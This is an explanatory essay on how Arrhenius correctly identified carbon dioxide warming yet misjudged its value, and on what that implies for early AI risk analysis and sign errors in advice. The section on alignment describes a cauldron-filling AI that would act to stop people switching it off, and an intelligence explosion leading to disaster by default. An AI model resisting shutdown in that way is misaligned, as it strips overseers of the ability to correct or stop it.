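# Right about the mechanism, wrong about what to do: greenhouse theory and early AI risk analysis

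## From a mechanism to a recommendation

The greenhouse effect occurs when gases in a planet's air let sunlight in but slow the escape of heat, which warms the planet. Carbon dioxide is one of those gases, and people add more of it to the air when they burn coal, oil or gas. Scientists had the core of this theory by the 1890s, long before most of them saw the warming as a danger. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, thought the warming would benefit people.

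He was right about the cause but, on present evidence, wrong about the benefit. His error raises the question of how far a correct account of a cause can guide action when the events are decades away. Researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous face the same question.

Four terms help separate the steps from a mechanism to a recommendation. A *mechanism* is the causal process that an analysis identifies, such as carbon dioxide trapping heat. A *valuation* is the judgement that a predicted outcome would be good or bad. *Sign* is whether an effect is good or bad on balance, or whether an action raises or lowers a harm. A *wrong-signed recommendation* is advice that, if followed, would worsen the outcome its author hoped to improve.

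### The 2013 study

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, gave an early statement of the problem for AI in *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013). MIRI argued that if more people had believed Arrhenius and burned fossil fuels faster for humanitarian reasons, the humanitarian effects would probably have been negative.

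The study began as a test of the case for MIRI's existence. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to build the best version of the objection that, even if AI arrives in the second half of this century, nobody could know so early what to do about it. Their emails, published as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), trace the objection to a question from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But Aaronson had meant something different, since he thought AI was centuries away. He said that a nearer date would almost certainly change his view of which tasks were pressing.

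Muehlhauser wanted the objection developed anyway. He suspected that attempts to steer a specific distant event tend to lose their effect, miss their target or backfire. If history supported this, it would count against MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI and in favour of broader measures, such as better decision-making institutions.

Sinick reviewed past attempts to look ahead and act. Sinick's introduction to the project (2013) listed eleven candidate cases, among them Arrhenius, China's one-child policy and long-term computer security research. MIRI had promised in advance to publish the whole exchange, and it released the findings after Sinick had looked at only a few cases, to get criticism early. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions.

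That caution was warranted. Sinick at first dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, largely because its authors were young and had thin credentials. About two weeks later he read most of it and found it careful and well qualified. He had given his first verdict on Arrhenius less than an hour after dismissing the book, and said himself that the verdict rested on "surface impressions", though he also thought the case deserved a closer look. Sinick also reported that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned about automation, had hardly revised his views as evidence came in. When a reader of MIRI's post asked what evidence he meant, Sinick replied that he no longer remembered and might not have had good reasons.

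Readers also pointed out that many of the listed cases are famous because someone turned out to be prescient or influential, so the list cannot be used to estimate a success rate. One reader proposed choosing a field and a search term in advance and studying whatever came up, which would have been a better design.

Most of this does not undermine the remark about Arrhenius, which does not depend on a success rate. His case alone shows that a very able scientist can be right about a mechanism and misjudge the value of its effects. The 2013 study cannot establish how often that happens.

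### What lies between a cause and advice

To get from a mechanism to a recommendation an analyst has to answer at least five questions.

| Question | In greenhouse theory | In AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cause operate? | Does added carbon dioxide warm the surface? | Can developers end up with a system whose goals they did not intend? |
| How strongly? | How many degrees does a doubling add? | How much damage could such a system do? |
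| How fast? | How soon will the amount double? | How soon will systems be that capable? |
| Is the result good or bad? | Does a warmer world leave people better or worse off? | Is a world shaped by those goals bad for people? |
| Does the proposed action push the intended way? | Would burning more or less fuel bring the climate people want? | Does a given law or research programme lower the danger or raise it? |

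Whether an effect is good or bad can depend on its strength and speed. A slight warming over many centuries and a large one within a lifetime may deserve opposite judgments, even though the physics is the same. Arrhenius greatly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, which may partly explain his optimism.

Valuation also depends on whose welfare counts and what an outcome is compared with. The report *Climate change and longtermism* finds that warming will disproportionately harm poorer people. Yet in almost all the models it draws on, average living standards rise above today's. Both can be true, since warming can do great harm in a world that is getting richer for other reasons.

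Sometimes understanding a mechanism makes it easy to see what to do. The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction and by 1934 foresaw its use in explosives. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts that he got the British War Office to accept the patent in 1936 and keep it secret. Sinick thought this a poor test of foresight, because the destructive potential was obvious and so was the reason to hide it from the Nazis. That obviousness makes the case a useful comparison with Arrhenius. Szilárd could be wrong about the physics, or about how long a secret would last, but hardly about whether a Nazi bomb would be bad. It was harder for Arrhenius to judge whether warming would be bad.

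Approving of an outcome is also different from recommending an action, and both are different from causing something to happen. Arrhenius welcomed a warmer climate but did not campaign for more coal. The German chemist Walther Nernst came closer to a recommendation. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2024), he fantasised about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the Earth. Nobody acted on the idea. Industry burned its coal for heat and power, and MIRI itself noted that people mostly ignored Arrhenius's predictions. The harm in MIRI's example is therefore counterfactual, meaning that it would have happened if people had turned Arrhenius's approval into a policy and carried it out.

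### How errors of sign combine

A small formula shows why confidence in a mechanism carries over so poorly to advice. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Suppose an analyst judges the sign of each link correctly with probability p₁, p₂ and so on, and that errors in different links are independent. The advice then has the right sign with probability

**½ × [1 + (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1) × … × (2pₙ − 1)]**

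To see why, score each link +1 if the analyst has its sign right and −1 if not, then multiply the scores. One error reverses the advice and a second reverses it back, so the product is +1 exactly when the advice points the right way. Each link's average score is 2p − 1. Because the scores are independent, the average of the product is the product of these averages. If that average is m, the product is +1 with probability ½(1 + m), since it can only be +1 or −1.

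Take an analyst who is 95% likely to be right about the direction of the cause, 70% likely to be right about whether the result is good or bad, and 70% likely to be right about what the proposed action does. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the advice has the right sign with probability of about 0.57. That is not much better than a coin toss. (Strength and speed have no sign of their own here. Mistakes about them do their damage by lowering the odds that the valuation is right.)

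Complete certainty about the cause would raise this analyst's chance of giving the right advice only from 0.57 to 0.58, whereas raising confidence in the valuation from 0.7 to 0.95 would raise that chance to about 0.66. Researchers who keep refining the mechanism because they know how to study it may be working on the part that would improve the advice least.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the result changes a lot without it. For any two links, the product (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) gains a term 4c, where c is the covariance between being right about one and being right about the other. If the valuation and the judgement about the action are always wrong together, their errors cancel every time and the advice is right with probability 0.95. If they are never wrong together, the errors never cancel and the probability drops to 0.41, which is worse than chance.

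The unfavourable pattern seems the more likely of the two when people have a stake in the answer. Someone who already wants to burn more coal needs only one convenient mistake, in whichever link of the argument stands in the way, and has no motive to make another. Correlation between advisers is a separate problem, because ten experts who share an assumption about valuation give little more evidence on that point than one.

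The number of links is not fixed either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an argument a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct effort. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes "deliberation ladders", in which such arguments pull in opposite directions one after another. One of his examples is funding for nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules:

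- It promises better medicine and clean energy, so fund it.
- It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, so do not.
- Less responsible people will develop it anyway, so fund it after all.
- The responsible developers are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare, so hold back.
- Serious preparation starts only once a large project is under way, and a project begun early takes longer, so start at once.

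Bostrom adds further rungs and sees no clear reason to think they are the last. Each rung adds another factor smaller than one to the formula. With ten rungs, each judged correctly nine times in ten, the probability that the advice has the right sign is about 0.55. He suggests changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument first seems to demand, since another such argument will probably come along.

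The formula leaves out two things that matter for decisions. If a supposed cause does not operate at all, acting on it wastes effort but need not do harm, and a two-valued score cannot represent that outcome. The formula also ignores the size of gains and losses. A 57% chance of helping can justify action when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but may be too low to justify it when the possible loss is large and permanent.

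### How the greenhouse effect works

In the 1820s the French mathematician and physicist Joseph Fourier asked why the night side of the Earth does not radiate away its heat and freeze. He answered that air lets visible sunlight through to the ground but obstructs the heat radiation, now called infrared, that the warmed ground gives off. The American Institute of Physics' *Simple Models of Climate Change* (2025) explains that Fourier compared the atmosphere to a box with a glass lid, knowing that the comparison was loose. The name "greenhouse effect" stuck, although such a box warms up mainly because the glass stops heated air from drifting away.

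In 1856 Eunice Newton Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, filled a glass tube with carbon dioxide, put it in the sun and measured how it heated. She suggested that an atmosphere with more of the gas would have made the planet warmer, but scientists ignored her note. Three years later the physicist John Tyndall, who did not know of it, tested which gases block heat radiation. He found that water vapour and carbon dioxide do, while nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let it through. Tyndall said the atmosphere raises the temperature beneath it much as a dam across a river deepens the water behind it.

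Physicists did not work out the details until the middle of the twentieth century. Heat radiation leaving the ground rises through many layers of air rather than meeting a single barrier. In each layer, molecules of water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some of the radiation. They pass the energy to the surrounding air or emit it again, partly upwards and partly back down. Air gets thinner and colder with height, and eventually the radiation reaches air thin enough for it to escape into space.

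Adding carbon dioxide makes those high, thin layers absorb more, so heat escapes to space from higher up. The air there is colder, and cold air radiates less. For a time the Earth takes in more energy from the Sun than it sends out. The surplus warms the upper air and everything below it, down to the ground, until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives.

Carbon dioxide matters even though water vapour is far more abundant and also traps a good deal of heat. Water moves in and out of the air within days, and the amount the air holds depends on temperature, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. When carbon dioxide warms the air a little, more water evaporates and adds its own warming, so the American Institute of Physics describes carbon dioxide as the "control knob" that sets the level of water vapour.

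### Alignment and the intelligence explosion

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. In a talk at Google on aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals, MIRI used the example of filling a cauldron, then discussed the problem of a suspend button. Even in this simple task, a machine that chooses its actions only by how likely they are to leave the cauldron full will favour actions that keep people from switching it off, because it can't fill the cauldron while it is off. No one asked for that, but the instruction doesn't rule it out. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap between instruction and intention in far more capable systems.

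An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine ability once machines can design better machines, with each generation speeding up work on the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s. *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a 2012 chapter from an online book, connects it to misalignment. The chapter argues that AI will come if science continues, that it will lead to an intelligence explosion, and that the default result is accidental disaster because nobody knows how to give a machine benevolent goals. This argument provides a mechanism and a judgment that the outcome is bad, but does not yet identify which actions would make the disaster less likely.

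A wrong sign does less damage if people can discover it in time, and evidence from other risks is mixed on whether they can. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 leads on efforts to head off a problem a decade or more in advance, with one researcher spending about half an hour on each. It looked for efforts, successful or not, to address severe and complex problems decades ahead, without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback along the way about whether the effort was working. It found no clear example. Even preparations that at first seemed to lack feedback usually had some. AI Impacts left open whether feedback is common enough that people preparing for advanced AI will get it too, or whether AI is an unusual case in which the solution has to work the first time. An intelligence explosion would make the second more likely.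 Carbon dioxide, by contrast, built up over decades, so people had time to measure it and change their minds.

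## Arrhenius and Ekholm: warming calculated and welcomed, 1894 to 1908

Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide warms the Earth while trying to explain the ice ages. Geologists of the 1890s knew that ice had once covered Scandinavia, most of Britain and much of Germany and Russia, but they could not agree on why the climate had changed so much. Members of the Stockholm Physics Society, which Arrhenius had founded, debated the question at their fortnightly meetings. In *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, the historian Elisabeth Crawford (1997) uses the society's minutes to show how lectures there by the geologist Arvid Högbom, on how carbon dioxide enters and leaves the air, came together with those by the meteorologist Nils Ekholm, on possible causes of the ice ages. Late in 1894 it occurred to Arrhenius that carbon dioxide might explain the ice ages.

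Arrhenius was in his mid-thirties and known for his work on how salts split into charged particles in water. The climate calculation took him about a year and between 10,000 and 100,000 sums. At the end of 1895 he complained to a friend that it was unbelievable that so trifling a matter had taken him so long.

### How the calculation worked

Arrhenius needed to know what share of the ground's heat the air absorbs, and how that share changes with the amount of carbon dioxide, which chemists then called carbonic acid. Nobody had measured this for heat from a body at 15 °C, roughly the Earth's average temperature, and he could not afford the apparatus to do it. *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896) instead used measurements of the full Moon's heat that the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made on many nights between 1885 and 1887.

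Heat from the Moon passes through more air, and so more carbon dioxide, when the Moon is low than when it is high. On humid nights it also passes through more water vapour. By comparing nights, Arrhenius could estimate how much heat each gas removed. Langley had spread the heat into a spectrum with a rock-salt prism, so Arrhenius could do this separately for 21 groups of rays. His absorption coefficients are the fractions of heat that a set amount of each gas let through. In one group, for example, he found that a vertical column's worth of carbon dioxide let through 93.4% of the heat, while a standard amount of water vapour let through 77.5%.

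The data were poor. Readings from different months disagreed so badly that Arrhenius multiplied some of them by as much as 2.31 to make them comparable. Three of his 42 coefficients implied that the gas had added heat to the ray, which is impossible, so he set them to zero. He found it reassuring that there were only three, arguing that worthless data would have produced about as many impossible values as possible ones. Langley had been more cautious and, according to Crawford, warned that his investigation had yielded "no conclusion which we are absolutely sure of".

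Arrhenius then added up the groups of rays to get the total share of the ground's heat that the air absorbs, which he called β. To turn β into a temperature he treated the air as a single layer. The layer absorbs a share β of the heat leaving the ground and sends it out again, half upwards and half downwards. Of every unit of heat that the ground gives off, 1 − β/2 therefore escapes to space. In a steady climate the escaping heat must equal the heat arriving from the Sun. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T, so for bare land

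**T⁴ is proportional to 1 / (2 − β)**

For ground at freezing point, raising β from 0.70 to 0.80 gives a warming of about 5.6 °C.

Arrhenius also allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. He assumed that relative humidity, the vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, would stay the same. He calculated the warming from the extra carbon dioxide alone, worked out how much more vapour the warmer air would contain, and then calculated the warming again. One more round was usually enough to settle the answer.

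He did this for bands of latitude from 70° north to 60° south, for four seasons and for five amounts of carbon dioxide. In his results, a 50% rise warmed the surface by about 3.4 °C on average, and a doubling by 5 to 6 °C. Cutting the gas to two thirds cooled the surface by almost as much as a 50% rise warmed it. Arrhenius inferred from these results that each time carbon dioxide grows by the same factor, temperature rises by about the same number of degrees. Climate scientists still use this rule as a good approximation.

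Arrhenius could now answer his original question about what caused the ice age. Middle latitudes had been 4 to 5 °C colder than at present, so carbon dioxide must have fallen to between 55% and 62% of its modern level. An earlier period with a mild Arctic would have needed two and a half to three times the modern level. Högbom had argued that volcanoes could have caused swings that large.

Arrhenius's colleagues were not convinced, and by May 1895 even Högbom preferred the idea that the poles had shifted. Arrhenius dismissed a rival theory by the Scottish scientist James Croll, who attributed the ice ages to changes in the Earth's orbit. Scientists now think that these changes set the timing of the ice ages and that carbon dioxide amplifies them. Arrhenius was therefore only half right about the ice ages, and his lasting result concerned a warming he had not set out to study.

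### What he left out

Arrhenius held fixed both cloud cover and the heat carried by winds and ocean currents. A warmer, damper world might have more clouds or fewer. He worked out that snow cools the ground by reflecting sunlight, and expected its retreat to strengthen the warming near the poles, but he left that effect out of his main results. Langley's data covered only modest changes in carbon dioxide, so Arrhenius had to extrapolate for a doubling or more, and he thought the extrapolated values were probably a little too high.

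He checked some of his other simplifications. Clouds covered about half the sky, and he estimated that they weakened the effect of carbon dioxide. He also knew that the air that radiates to space is much higher and about 42 °C colder than the air that absorbs most of the ground's heat. This difference strengthened the effect. The two corrections almost cancelled out, so he kept the simple formula.

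Scientists now measure the warming effect of carbon dioxide by climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature when the amount of the gas in the atmosphere doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Arrhenius's first answer was nearly twice the best estimate, mainly because he overstated how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. His figures for water vapour were much closer to modern ones. In his popular book *Worlds in the Making* (1908), he lowered his answer to 4 °C but kept the theory, even though the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström had by then attacked all of it. Using measurements of moonlight, Arrhenius got the direction of the effect right and its size roughly right.

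### Högbom's budget and the timing error

An estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide matters in practice only if carbon dioxide might double. Högbom had produced numbers that helped answer that question while studying limestone. He listed the processes that add carbon dioxide to the air or remove it, and tried to quantify them. He thought volcanoes were the main natural source. The main loss was weathering, in which rocks slowly combine with carbon dioxide and rivers carry the products to the sea.

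In the passage that Arrhenius translated for his 1896 paper, Högbom also estimated that the world produced 500 million tons of coal a year, enough to increase the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth. Weathering removed roughly the same amount, so Högbom treated coal as replacing a natural loss, and he expected industry's contribution to be temporary. According to the American Institute of Physics, he also doubted that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would ever double.

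Arrhenius calculated that the sea would absorb five-sixths of any carbon dioxide added to the air, limiting the rise. He used this figure in a popular lecture in Stockholm in February 1896. The printed version included an estimate that burning coal would take 3,000 years to change the climate substantially.

Historians disagree about the 3,000-year figure. The American Institute of Physics says atmospheric carbon dioxide would take that long to double. Crawford says doubling would take 3,000 years without oceans and 500 years with them, which cannot be right because oceans absorb the gas and slow its rise.

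By Högbom's figures, coal adds a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air each year, and one sixth of that stays there. Carbon dioxide therefore rises by one six-thousandth of its original amount a year, or by half in 3,000 years. If the sea absorbed none of it, the same rise would take 500 years. Crawford also reports that Arrhenius expected 3 to 4 °C of warming over the period, which matches his 1896 results for a 50% rise. A doubling would have meant 5 to 6 °C. So the 3,000 years referred to a 50% rise with the sea included, and Crawford's account has the two dates the wrong way round.

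The estimate also assumed that people would go on burning coal at the same rate, and they were already burning more every year. The American geologist Charles Van Hise gave coal output as 511.5 million tons in 1889 and 723.3 million in 1899. The figures come from a 1912 book that a blog post, *climate can man change it* (2009), reproduces. They imply growth of about 3.5% a year. If growth continues at a rate r, the time t until coal has added as much as 3,000 years of burning at the starting rate is

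**t = ln(1 + 3,000r) / r**

If only r changes, to 0.0346 (growth of 3.5% a year), t is about 134 years. The table shows how the waiting time depends on each assumption, starting from Högbom's thousandth.

| Assumption | Years to a 50% rise | Years to a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant coal use, sea takes nothing | 500 | 1,000 |
| Constant coal use, sea takes five sixths | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Growth of 3.5% a year, sea takes nothing | 84 | 103 |
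| Growth of 3.5% a year, sea takes five sixths | 134 | 154 |

Arrhenius put his effort into the chemistry of the sea, but the assumption about how much coal people would burn mattered most. If coal use is constant, the sea delays a 50% rise by 2,500 years. If coal use doubles every 20 years, the delay is only 50 years, because the growth soon makes up for any fixed share that the water absorbs. Whether Arrhenius meant a 50% rise or a doubling makes a difference of 3,000 years if coal use is constant, and 20 years if it grows.

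Counting 134 years from 1896 gives 2030. Carbon dioxide is likely to pass one and a half times its 1896 level in the early 2030s, but the agreement is partly luck. Fossil fuel emissions grew more slowly than 3.5% a year over the whole period, but the sea absorbed much less than five sixths of them because its deep water takes up the gas very slowly.

In the 1908 book, Arrhenius did note that coal burning was "rapidly increasing". The world was burning about 900 million tons a year by 1904, and he calculated that this added one part in 700 to the carbon dioxide in the air. He estimated that coal released seven times as much carbon dioxide as weathering and peat formation removed. Carbon dioxide would rise faster still, he said, if the increase in burning went on. He therefore expected industry to change the air noticeably "in the course of a few centuries". That was far sooner than his lecture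 had suggested, but he did not work out what steady growth would do. At the 1904 rate, a 50% rise would still have taken about 2,100 years.

### Who welcomed the warming, and who proposed to cause it

In the 1896 lecture, Arrhenius said the change would let distant descendants live "under a warmer sky and in a less harsh environment". He again welcomed it in 1908, writing that "we may hope to enjoy ages with more equable and better climates", especially in colder regions. He also expected "much more abundant crops" for a growing population.

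The remark about crops rested on a calculation. A Polish botanist, Emil Godlewski, had found that some plants absorb carbon dioxide in proportion to the amount in the air, up to a limit far above the natural level. Arrhenius inferred that doubling the gas would double what plants absorb. He added that the resulting 4 °C of warming would speed their growth by half, making the total increase threefold.

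People complained that their generation was wasting coal without a thought for the future. Arrhenius replied with the consolation that burning it would improve the climate.

Ekholm went further in a long 1901 paper for the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society*. He expected coal burning to cause an obvious warming within some thousands of years. He thought people might hasten it by burning coal in shallow seams, and might also influence the amount of carbon dioxide by controlling plant growth and shielding weathering rocks from the air. Such control, in his view, could regulate the future climate and prevent another ice age. He said it was too early to judge how far it could go, but he found the possibility grand.

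Walther Nernst's idea of setting fire to useless coal seams was more direct, though the evidence for it is thin. Nernst also thought the extra carbon dioxide would fertilise crops. The American Institute of Physics traces the story to the historian Thomas Kuhn's interview with the physicist James Franck, who had known Nernst in Berlin and was recalling conversations from decades earlier. In a session published as the Institute's *Interview of James Franck* (1962), Franck described Nernst as highly intelligent and eager to win arguments, so Nernst may have meant the idea as a provocation. The archive warns that people's memories of the same event often differ.

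Van Hise passed on Arrhenius's results to American readers and, according to *climate can man change it*, expected plants to grow more luxuriantly everywhere.

As far as is known, Ekholm and Van Hise did not campaign for burning more coal either, so the harm in MIRI's 2013 example stayed hypothetical. Ekholm came closest to giving advice that would have made things worse, but his advice depended on an ice age approaching, in which case adding carbon dioxide might well be right. The plan goes wrong if people carry it out too early, and Ekholm had no good way to tell when the ice would return. Climate scientists now think the next ice age would be tens of thousands of years away even without human emissions.

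### Why warming looked like a benefit

For a Swede in 1896, the danger from climate was cold. Sweden has long winters and a short growing season, and ice sheets have left marks on its landscape. In his 1908 book, Arrhenius raised the fear that a new ice age would drive Europeans from their homes into Africa. He answered that coal burning, with help from volcanoes, made this unlikely. Crawford connects Arrhenius's attitude with the "optimistic evolutionism" he shared with many contemporaries.

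His own results also made the warming look gentle. They showed more warming in winter than in summer over most of the globe, and smaller differences between day and night. The expected rise was also slow. At 3.4 °C over 3,000 years, it was about a tenth of a degree per century, which farmers and builders could adapt to without noticing.

The growth calculation removes most of this reassurance. The same 3.4 °C over 134 years averages about 2.5 °C per century, but by Arrhenius's rule about 1.5 °C of the 3.4 °C would come in the last 20 years if temperatures responded to the gas without delay. People would then have to replace crops, buildings and drainage within their working lives.

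Arrhenius could have seen other problems in his own numbers. His table gave about 5 °C of warming near the equator for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but he singled out the colder regions when he described the benefits. People in hot places stood to gain much less, and many of them would lose. He had also found that a fall of 4 to 5 °C was enough to bury northern Europe in ice, so he had little reason to assume that the rise he welcomed, which was about as large, would be harmless. He also didn't consider what melting ice would do to coasts.

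Arrhenius's optimism has a serious defence, because mild warming does bring benefits. Cold weather kills people, northern farmers gain from longer summers, and most crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. For a small, slow warming in a cold country, the gains could exceed the losses. But the benefits are smaller than Arrhenius supposed. In open-field trials, raising carbon dioxide by about half has increased wheat and rice yields by roughly 10 to 20%, far short of a threefold gain for a doubling. A warming of 4 to 6 °C is also not mild. The benefits justify optimism about the first degree or so in some places, but Arrhenius was optimistic about several degrees everywhere.

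### The opposite mistake in a newspaper

One early notice of his work treated the warming as a catastrophe. On 15 October 1902 the *Selma Morning Times*, an Alabama newspaper, printed an item headed "Hint to Coal Consumers", which the Zinn Education Project reproduces. The item credited "Svend Arrhenius" with a new theory of human extinction. According to the item, coal smoke would warm the air until, after "a few cycles of 10,000 years", the Earth baked at close to the boiling point of water.

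Arrhenius had not predicted this, and his own rule excludes it. At 5.5 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, heating the Earth from 15 °C to 100 °C would take more than 15 doublings. The American Institute of Physics estimates that the coal and other fossil fuels people can readily burn contain about ten times as much carbon as the air. Even if people burned all of it and the carbon stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would double fewer than four times, which by his rule would warm the Earth by about 19 °C.

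A small New Zealand paper gave a more accurate account in August 1912, reporting soberly that burning coal makes the air "a more effective blanket for the earth" (IFLScience, *There's More To That 1912 News Article Linking Coal To Climate Change*, 2018). The Alabama item was right that too much warming would be bad, and on that point it was closer to the modern view than Arrhenius. But its warning relied on a number with no basis in his work, so a reader who checked the number would have had good reason to dismiss the warning.

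## The saturation objection, 1900 to 1956

By 1902, most of the few scientists who followed the subject thought Arrhenius's theory had failed. Their main reason was saturation, the claim that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs all the heat radiation it can, so adding more makes no difference. If they were right, burning coal could not warm the Earth, and it was pointless to ask whether a warmer Earth would be a good thing. Most meteorologists still accepted the saturation argument fifty years later.

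### Koch's tube

In 1900 the Uppsala physicist Knut Ångström, in *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensäure bei der Absorption*, reported two experiments with tubes of carbon dioxide. He had done one himself in June 1896, at 3,252 metres on a mountain on Tenerife, by pointing a tube of carbon dioxide and a tube of plain air at the Sun and comparing the heat that came through. The carbon dioxide absorbed less than 1.5% of the heat. Ångström concluded that the air above the mountain had already absorbed almost all the rays that carbon dioxide absorbs strongly. He had therefore found something like saturation in sunlight before he studied the heat that the ground gives off.

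Ångström relied on his assistant, J. Koch, who filled a tube 30 cm long with carbon dioxide at about normal air pressure and sent through it the heat from a black body, an ideal emitter of radiation, at 100 °C. The gas absorbed about 10% of the heat. Koch then lowered the pressure to two thirds, which removed a third of the gas, and the absorption changed by at most 0.4% of the total radiation. Ångström inferred that 30 cm of the gas absorbed nearly as much as any amount could. From the known width of the absorption bands, the ranges of wavelength that the gas blocks, he estimated that carbon dioxide could stop at most 16% of the Earth's heat. He thought that changes in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would hardly matter unless it fell below a fifth of its level at the time.

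The climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, writing as raypierre (2007), recalculated the experiment from modern data in *Part II*. Koch's figure for the full tube was nearly right, but he had overrated his precision. Removing a third of the gas should have reduced the absorption by about 1% of the heat entering the tube. The gas absorbed only a tenth of that heat, so the absorption itself fell by about a tenth.

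Koch had also compared two amounts that were too similar and too small. At the time, the carbon dioxide above any spot on the ground would have filled a tube about 2.5 metres long. Because the gas absorbs less strongly in the thin upper air, a tube of about 1.25 metres would have approximated the atmosphere's absorption fairly well. Pierrehumbert thinks that comparing tubes of 10 cm and 1 metre would probably have shown how absorption grows with the amount of gas, even with the instruments of 1900.

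Ångström's criticism of Arrhenius's data was better founded. Moonlight is so faint that Langley had to use a wide slit, which blurred his spectrum too much for anyone to reliably separate carbon dioxide's absorption from water vapour's. Arrhenius had found carbon dioxide absorbing across most of the infrared, whereas direct measurements showed three bands. His coefficients also implied that carbon dioxide alone would hold back about 60% of the Earth's heat in very dry air.

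Many scientists found an argument about water vapour more persuasive than Koch's tube experiment. Water vapour is far more plentiful than carbon dioxide, and in the spectrographs of the time its absorption bands completely covered those of carbon dioxide. If water vapour already absorbed all the heat at those wavelengths, extra carbon dioxide would have none left to absorb.

The news reached American meteorologists in a *Monthly Weather Review* notice titled *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption* (1901). It carried the initials of Frank Very, who had worked with Langley on the Moon measurements, and of the editor, Cleveland Abbe. They reminded geologists who had taken up Arrhenius's views that his hypothesis "evidently fails in the light of present knowledge".

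### Why saturated air still warms the ground

Ångström asked how much of the ground's heat the air absorbs. The Earth's temperature depends on how much heat escapes to space, and that amount can change even when the air already absorbs all the heat the ground gives off.

Each square metre of the Earth absorbs about 240 watts from the Sun on average. To stay at a steady temperature, it must send the same amount back to space. If the air trapped no heat, the ground would radiate this energy directly to space, and its temperature would be about −18 °C.

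Now add a layer of air with enough gas to absorb all the ground's heat. Only this layer can radiate to space, so it has to send 240 watts upwards. It sends the same amount downwards. The ground then receives 240 watts from the Sun and 240 from the air, and must be warm enough to give off 480.

Adding a second layer of the same kind on top would not change how much of the ground's heat the air absorbs, because the lower layer already absorbs all of it. But the upper layer now has to send 240 watts to space, and it also sends 240 down, so it needs 480 watts from the lower layer. The lower layer therefore gives off 480 watts in each direction, and the ground receives 720.

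| Layers of opaque air | Share of the ground's heat absorbed | Heat reaching the ground (watts per square metre) | Ground temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 240 | −18 °C |
| 1 | 100% | 480 | 30 °C |
| 2 | 100% | 720 | 62 °C |

Arrhenius's 1896 formula treated the atmosphere as a single layer, so the temperature it gives stops rising once the air absorbs all the infrared radiation from the ground. Saturation was therefore a fair objection to his model, though not to the greenhouse effect itself.

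The temperatures in the table are too high because the calculation leaves out convection, the rise of warm air, which also carries heat away from the ground. Convection keeps the lower atmosphere cooling with height at a fairly constant rate, about 6.5 °C per kilometre. Heat escapes to space from many heights, but the average is roughly 5 km, where the air is about −18 °C. The ground, 5 km below, is 32.5 °C warmer, at 14.5 °C.

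Suppose extra carbon dioxide raises that average height by 150 metres. The air there is about 1 °C colder, so the Earth sends out nearly 4 watts per square metre less than it takes in. The Earth then warms until the air at the new height reaches −18 °C. Since temperature still falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the ground also ends up about 1 °C warmer. *A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) gives 4 watts per square metre as the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, so a doubling raises the average height by about 150 metres. More water vapour and less snow cover then add further warming.

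Venus is an extreme case. Its dense atmosphere is almost pure carbon dioxide and, as Pierrehumbert notes, is saturated in the sense Ångström had in mind, but more carbon dioxide would still make the planet hotter.

The Earth's air is saturated only in part of the spectrum. raypierre finds that before industrialisation it was opaque between about 13.5 and 17 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Outside that range carbon dioxide absorbs more and more weakly, and adding more of it widens the opaque range. Because absorption falls by roughly the same factor with each step away from the centre, each doubling widens the range by about the same amount. This explains Arrhenius's rule that multiplying the gas by a given factor always produces the same warming. If carbon dioxide absorbed equally well at all these wavelengths, a doubling would warm the Earth by about 50 °C. Ångström was right that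 each addition has less effect than the one before, but the effect is not close to zero, as he thought.

He came close to seeing the layer argument. On the last page of his paper he wrote that with less carbon dioxide, heat would have to cross a thicker layer of air before the gas had absorbed its full share, which would spread the warmth a little more through the atmosphere. But he treated this as a detail. The American physicist William Humphreys came similarly close in 1920. He denied that doubling carbon dioxide would appreciably change the total absorption, but the American Institute of Physics notes that he expected it to change "the vertical distribution or location of the absorption". Neither man asked how a change in location would affect the heat leaving the top of the atmosphere.

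### Arrhenius's replies and the German dispute

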